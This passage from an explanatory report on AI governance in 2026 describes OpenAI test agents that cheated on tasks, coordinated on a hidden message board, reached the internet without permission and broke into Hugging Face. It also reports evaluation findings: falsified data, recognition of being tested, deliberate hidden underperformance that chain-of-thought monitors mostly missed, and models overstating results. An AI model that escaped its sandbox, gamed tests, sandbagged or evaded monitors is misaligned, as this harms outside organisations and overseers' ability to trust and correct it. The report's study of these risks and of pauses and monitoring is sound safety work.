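OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Training explains the rest, because it rewarded some of the cheating. As reinforcement learning went on, the research model cheated in more complicated ways and sent more unauthorised messages. The danger was therefore growing before the test began, and OpenAI had several chances to notice it.

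| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees both kinds of behaviour |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected service, which erases the message board, and the agents create a new one |
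| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The attack began 44 days after an agent first reached the internet. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they accidentally cleared the board and restarted the tests. Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it before any alarm went off at OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close watch on what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

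OpenAI had good monitors by then, including the one it had built for the long-running model, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure attacking ability. It made sense to turn off refusals, since a model that refuses a task can't show whether it could have done it. But the monitors could have run, because an alert to the security team doesn't lower the model's score until somebody acts on it. The company later estimated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

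These choices made the test more dangerous than ordinary use. When OpenAI reran similar tasks with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

Outsiders have checked part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. However, OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The warnings from late May fall outside that period, so the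 explanation of why nobody acted on them comes from OpenAI itself.

### Escapes at other developers

Other developers had similar accidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted, within two weeks, to breaching outside institutions while testing models. On 5 August, Meta admitted that one of its models had broken into another organisation's computer system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) attributes this to a set-up mistake by an independent company testing the model for Meta. Responsible AI principles encourage outside testing, but in this case it led to the break-in.

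Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including what in the training led to them. The European Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes, according to press reports.

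So many cases in one summer are hard to blame on a single badly configured sandbox. The researchers Axios cites doubt that better security alone will prevent further cases as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also have to change what their training rewards. OpenAI says it is now doing this, for example by rewarding models that recognise a broken task and stop.

### OpenAI's rule for halting development

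OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One requirement for tracking a danger is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI therefore reserves its strictest rules for cases where learning by trial and error works worst.

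There are two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft during development and have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

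A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI is then to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is risk avoidance with a condition for resuming development, much like Anthropic's original pause.

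The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees the decisions.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic instead uses its competitors' behaviour to decide when it has to delay. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it announced its decisions about Astra.

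Safeguards are adequate under the framework if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't quantify how much is sufficient. When the current version came out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the sections on safeguards include almost nothing about how sure the company has to be, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The thresholds are more specific, but people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed one.

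People disagreed in July about whether the models behind the Hugging Face attack had reached Critical, the level that required a pause. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports the view that they might have. The agents had found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that no person directed, which sounds much like the definition of Critical. Whether it fits depends partly on how well protected the targets were. OpenAI never gave the research model that rating, but it did deactivate and encrypt the model and restrict researchers' access, so the rating would have changed little for that model. It could have mattered for other work, because OpenAI would have needed standards for Critical models a few weeks sooner.

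### What OpenAI slowed down

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, which is a modest form of the precautionary principle. It paused only the internal Astra activities that fell short of its new security controls. OpenAI's framework requires development to halt until the company has specified standards for Critical models. On 18 August, the company said it had defined the stronger requirements and begun to put them in place over the preceding weeks. Whether it followed its own rule exactly depends on when those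 standards counted as specified, which OpenAI itself decides.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing its own model over cybersecurity. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public four months earlier, but that limited only its release, while OpenAI was also holding back training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that some of its restrictions date from the Hugging Face incident and others from the finding about Astra.

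| What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet | From the discovery in July until each job met new security rules |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the stricter controls | From 7 August, with many jobs still paused on 18 August |
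| Public release of Astra | Until 3 September |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the pause as the first time the company had stopped parts of its development over safety. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping a run in progress. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the people on call have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is unusual in this field and much stricter than OpenAI's handling of the outage that began on 4 July.

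The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how much could still go wrong in that hour. The agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, so an hour's delay would have left them time for roughly 150, most of which would have failed. In July, they had ten days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's first alert. A faster group of agents could do more in an hour, and the hour begins only when a monitor notices something.

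OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the inference it covers (inference means running a model rather than adjusting it). If all of a research team's inference were monitored and its budget stayed fixed, the team could do 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, as much as before. Over a year, it would lose the equivalent of nearly nine weeks.

On these numbers, a company that cared only about its own speed might prefer to skip the monitoring. Monitoring would have to prevent more than four two-week pauses a year to make up for the nine weeks it takes. This comparison is crude because the pause and the monitoring affected different parts of the work. It also leaves out the cost of the investigation, for which experts told Fortune the computing alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Most importantly, it leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and the other services.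 This level of monitoring is clearly justified only if a developer counts harm to outsiders.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). That was 27 days after it said it could not rule out the Critical level. Nobody outside the company knows how long the delay was, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. If Astra could otherwise have been released on 7 August, the finding delayed it by 27 days, or 41 counting all of the earlier two-week pause in training. The true delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI was still testing the model in the week of 7 August.

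Even 41 days is less than the average gap of 44 days between OpenAI's releases the previous winter. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said on 7 August that it needed "a little longer to do this safely". Because the delay was short and OpenAI had a leading model again within a month, it is little evidence for or against Anthropic's worry that a careful developer that pauses will fall behind the frontier.

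### The evidence for releasing Astra

On 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also states that the company believes the safeguards were sufficient.

The evidence that Astra was dangerous came mostly from OpenAI's own experts. They had it attack a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system, supervising it without offering ideas. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts found that their version lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Results from Irregular, a security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack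 on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that failure to argue that the model was still only High, but it chose the more cautious reading.

The evidence that Astra was safe enough to release is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported two main comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden cybersecurity requests that use tricks to get past its training | 59 per cent | 91.5 per cent |
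| Attacks a decoy system when it is stuck on a very hard task | 56 per cent | 0 per cent |

The first comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI wrote the tricks to work on earlier models. A determined attacker would also still have a good chance of getting through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 59 per cent of cases (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). OpenAI has other layers of defence, including classifiers and account bans, so the real chance is lower. It also restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, with vetted defenders to follow.

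The second comparison comes from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. Its engineers took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting target in the surrounding system. Astra never attacked it, an impressive change from GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys of this kind. But the test used only two planted services. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that passing such tests does not establish that the model will respect limits elsewhere.

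UK AISI ran a similar test and got a different result. It simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether using the internet was allowed, Astra tried to attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 such tasks could still expect about 40 attempts. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the result is less alarming, but good behaviour in other simulations is also weaker evidence of how it would behave outside them.

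Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty during its three days with a near-final version of Astra. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, its written reasoning recognised that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed this awareness so often and the testing time was so short.

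The best picture of ordinary behaviour probably comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks based on OpenAI's internal work. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Misbehaviour was serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting data without asking. Astra was clearly better, but at the same rate it would receive about 630 serious flags in a million tasks.

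Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Astra can control what it writes there much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes and fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack on a decoy, so open break-ins like the one at Hugging Face should still be visible.

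Hidden underperformance is a problem for OpenAI's framework because the company rates a model High or Critical largely based on tests, and a model that deliberately failed them could be rated too low. Astra hid its mistakes only when instructed to, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But the company acknowledged that if the model covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI required monitoring for all of Astra's tool use in the same month that it found monitoring had become less dependable.

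OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. UK AISI, Apollo and Irregular contributed findings, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavourable ones. But it did not make the release depend on the three organisations' approval, and at least two of them had little time. UK AISI could not finish testing how well monitors would work on Astra as an agent, which was one of the most important open questions.

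### Learning from use, and harm during testing

These events support two different readings. OpenAI can say that it found problems in limited use, fixed them and produced a safer model, as it did with the long-running model. Even the Hugging Face incident led to better monitoring, stronger isolation and a new test. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most measures of behaviour. No one at OpenAI had predicted that thousands of agents would organise themselves on a message board, so it is hard to see how planning alone would have prevented it.

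The other reading is that OpenAI learned its lesson through harm to outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test of OpenAI's models. The usual argument for iterative deployment is that a developer can keep harm small by choosing who gets a model and when. But OpenAI never planned to release the main model in this test, so no decision about release could have protected anyone. OpenAI was running the test because it wanted to be careful about deployment.

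The second reading matters more for responsible AI because it shows that pre-deployment evaluation isn't automatically safe. A test can expose the public if the sandbox fails, as it did in July. The first reading is still right about the long-running model, where monitors were on and staff paused access when they saw something wrong. Staff also saw something wrong in the Hugging Face case, in late May, but nobody with the power to stop the work understood it. OpenAI had not yet applied what it had learned about monitoring models in use to the models it was testing.

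OpenAI gave its agents weaker protections than its customers had and tightened them after an accident. The biologists who began recombinant DNA research did the opposite, starting under strict rules and relaxing them as the evidence came in. Since July, OpenAI has worked more like the biologists, stopping risky jobs first and restarting each one when it met the new requirements. This slows development, but the Astra delay suggests that the time lost can be weeks rather than years.

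Some people think a company acting alone can't do enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that developers and countries need tools for coordinating the pace of development. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, went further. He told Axios that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" and that governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems. OpenAI's pause can't show whether they are right, because it was short and the company decided for itself when to end it.

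OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them at all. The models then go through a period of restricted use before they become widely available inside the company as coding agents. OpenAI has not said how long that period lasts.

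## Waiting periods before new models help to build their successors

In November 2026, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to make future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a law that would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. Such a wait would apply whether or not anyone found the model dangerous. It would lengthen the development cycle, which is useful mainly if AI has begun to shorten it.

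### How much AI speeds up AI research

If each model does more of the work of building the next one, the time between models may keep shrinking. Anthropic's figures show Claude taking on more of this work. In June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. By September the share was over 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. In the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though this estimate relied on ratings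 by Anthropic's own models.

A 45-fold increase in code accompanied roughly a doubling in the pace of progress, so the amount of code is a poor measure of the pace of research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, measuring progress with a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

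Even the doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

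Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took no part in the study, thinks a doubling implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's abilities depend on computing as well as on better methods, so doubling overall progress requires finding new methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The result depends heavily on weighting labour and computing equally. If labour counted for three quarters, tripling the rate would take only about 4.3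 times as much labour (3^(4/3)).

Models are also improving quickly at the kind of work that AI research needs. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported on 20 November that the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing was doubling about every 3.6 months. (METR measures length by how long a skilled person would take, and most of the tasks involve software.) At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older doubling time of seven months, which Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, take from METR's work in January. But the doubling time doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from people or extra computing.

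The best evidence on the other side comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still did not fully solve the task. Fist and Khan add that, as of August, Epoch's general index of AI capabilities showed no recent acceleration.

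METR and Epoch could both be right. AI may be speeding up the parts of research whose results are easy to check, while people still supply most of the new ideas. If so, developers still need people in every cycle, and a waiting period mostly prepares for a time when AI can complete a cycle without them.

### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

In September, Amodei first called for a slowdown, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He wanted independent evaluators inside companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China.

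His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

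The waiting period was the most specific part of the proposal. Companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, while Amodei thinks no company should allow full recursive self-improvement. He meant the waiting period to draw a clear line somewhere between the two.

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. The table gives those that hold something back, next to the proposed legal wait.

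| Measure | What it holds back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable | 14 days after training |
| Delay to pre-training | The start of pre-training for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Pause in releases | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve |
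| Proposed legal wait | Use of a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, at any frontier company | 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it |

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day waiting period, and that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Calling them experiments fits Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

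Anthropic delayed pre-training to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). More than 100 technical staff are also moving from capabilities teams to safety and security work, following dozens who moved earlier.

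Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, so investors did not treat the news as a serious loss. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are probably best placed to settle the question. They come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

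### How much a wait slows development

Suppose each model takes 120 days to build, and work on it cannot start until staff can use the previous model. If staff must wait *w* days before using each new model, each cycle takes 120 + *w* days, and the rate at which new models appear falls by the fraction *w*/(120 + *w*). A 14-day wait reduces the rate by about 10 per cent (14/134), and a 90-day wait by about 43 per cent (90/210).

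The same wait has a bigger effect on shorter cycles:

| Cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

The main attraction of a waiting period is that it limits how many generations of models a company can build in a year, however fast AI becomes at research. A company that needs each model to build the next could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or about four with a 90-day wait. By contrast, delaying a single training run by six weeks would not limit how fast the company could go afterwards.

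Staff can keep working with the previous model during the wait, although the calculation assumes that they do nothing useful. If the previous model lets them work 80 per cent as fast as the new one would, a 14-day wait delays them by only 20 per cent of 14 days, or 2.8 days, and slows the sequence by about 2 per cent. A 90-day wait delays them by 18 days and slows it by 13 per cent. If the first weeks of a cycle go on jobs for which the old model is just as good, such as preparing data, a short wait may cause no delay. The limit of 26 generations a year also no longer applies, because the old model can build the next one by itself.

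More detailed models of AI progress give similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a simulation from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two".

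In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project. These are based on the generous assumptions that the legal wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
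| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run is better when it starts. These estimates and Gould and Bostock's come from the same group's simulation, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but the explanation for the small effect doesn't depend on the simulation's details.

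Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, reached a higher figure and was still appalled. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits, which probably overstates their effect. His main objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must do so too.

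A stricter wait would slow research more, because researchers would lose much more by falling back on an old model. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested letting companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research directly, with a 15 per cent cap on the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI progress, by a year. A cap slows research with old models as well as new ones. Amodei is open to capping research computing but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to make their technology safer.

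### What a developer can learn during the wait

A waiting period is meant both to delay a new model's work on its successors and to give people time to find out what is wrong with the model before that work begins.

A 14-day wait leaves little time to test a new model before it helps to build its successor. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes a European code of practice that considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks, and 14 calendar days contain only ten business days. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of them testing it. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, which would have taken up nearly all of a 60-day wait.

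Anthropic's wait also ends on the fifteenth day, whatever the tests find. The delay to pre-training is stricter in this respect because Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied, although the company alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a legally required waiting period for safety testing. A developer would send an outside auditor a hash (a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights) of each checkpoint. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find.

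Wang's rule is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it bars a new model from all work until the waiting period ends. Anthropic's rule bars only research that makes future models more capable, so someone has to decide which projects count. For example, a tool that finds faults in training runs might serve both safety and capability.

The fingerprint also addresses test results that describe an outdated model. Engineers could keep training a checkpoint while testers examined it, but the later version would be a new checkpoint with its own waiting period, so staff would use only versions that had been available for testing for the full time. Wang decided against also stopping training during the waiting period, because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints and researchers would save up improvements and apply them all at once later.

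Sometimes waiting is more dangerous than using a new model early. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, Wang would let the auditor approve early use for that purpose alone. Waiting could also cause milder problems in ordinary work. OpenAI found Astra much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol on most measures, so a wait would have kept staff using the worse-behaved model for longer, though they would have known more about that model's faults.

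### Rivals, defenders and antitrust law

Fist and Khan consider slowing AI progress a drastic step because AI could benefit medicine and the economy, and they find the evidence on acceleration unclear. They think governments should prepare to slow automated research but not do so yet. If slowing it became necessary, officials should specify which activities were dangerous and encourage companies to move resources from those to defence, safety research and practical applications. A waiting period alone does little to shift resources in this way, because researchers can keep using their computers with the previous model. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff is closer to what Fist and Khan recommend.

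Foreign competition is the most common argument against slowing down. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by 126 days and did not slow Chinese ones, it would use up roughly a third to two-thirds of that lead.

But Chinese developers would probably slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that they learn partly by training their models on the output of American ones, and might steal weights or methods, so slower American progress leaves them less to copy. Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that months are the wrong measure of the American lead, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, that computing power increasingly does the work of extra researchers. The argument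 weakens if export controls on chips fail, or if China pools its computing power in one project while American companies divide theirs. It also supports only a moderate slowdown. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

In the United States, companies that slow down together may break antitrust law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said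 that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The legal danger arises when each company offers to wait if the others do. A company that waits on its own has made no agreement for a court to examine, and neither have companies that obey a law. Anthropic's position is close to a conditional offer, since it adopted a 14-day wait alone and wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. That gives it a practical reason to ask for legislation. Critics often suspect that large companies want rules because small ones can't afford to follow them. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. A wait that applies only to companies at or near the frontier would fit that description.

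A delay can also keep useful tools from people who defend against attacks. Anthropic's pause in releases has this effect, because defenders can't use the new models while the company improves its classifiers against misuse, just as most software maintainers couldn't use Mythos Preview in the spring. The waiting period avoids this problem because it restricts only the use of a model to improve other models, so a company could release the model to hospitals and software maintainers on the first day.

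### Models that stay inside the company

In late November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

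METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made the same argument almost two years earlier. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, staff can misuse it, and it can act against its developers' wishes. METR therefore wanted evaluations earlier in development, along with stronger security.

Companies have been slow to act on this. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, recalls that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI had just disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. A waiting period can't replace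 internal safeguards, because if nobody monitors the model afterward, a two-week wait only delays the risk.

One proposal would remove the gap between internal and public models. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post written while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, recommends that companies release a model before using it in their own AI research, at least once models can do nearly all of that research. A model with hidden aims that did this research could pass those aims on to its successors, and it might be too late to intervene by the time the company decided whether to release one of them. Public use would reveal the first model's faults where less was at stake. It would also prevent one company from gaining abilities that nobody else knew about, a danger that worries Fist and Khan too.

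The post acknowledges that criminals would get the model sooner and that competitors could use it to speed up their own research. The rule might also encourage the haste it aims to prevent, since a company eager to start on the next model would have another reason to release the current one. The rule suits a model whose worst faults are visible and repairable. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, Wang's rule is safer, because testers examine the model before staff or the public can use it.

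By contrast, Anthropic will hold back new models from the public until its classifiers improve, with no fixed end date, but may use them in capability research after 14 days. At least once, it has also limited staff use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Without such an extra restriction, if the classifiers took 90 days to improve, staff could use a new model to build its successor for 76 days before the public could use it.

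## The US Defense Department's move from caution to speed

Amodei wants companies to wait before they use a new model to develop its successors, whereas the US Defense Department wants to be able to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their public release. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and spent several years turning them into procedures. In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, decided that moving too slowly was the bigger danger.

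### Principles, pathway and directive

Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted five principles in February 2020 on the advice of a board of outside experts:

1. Responsible. Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops and uses AI.
2. Equitable. The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
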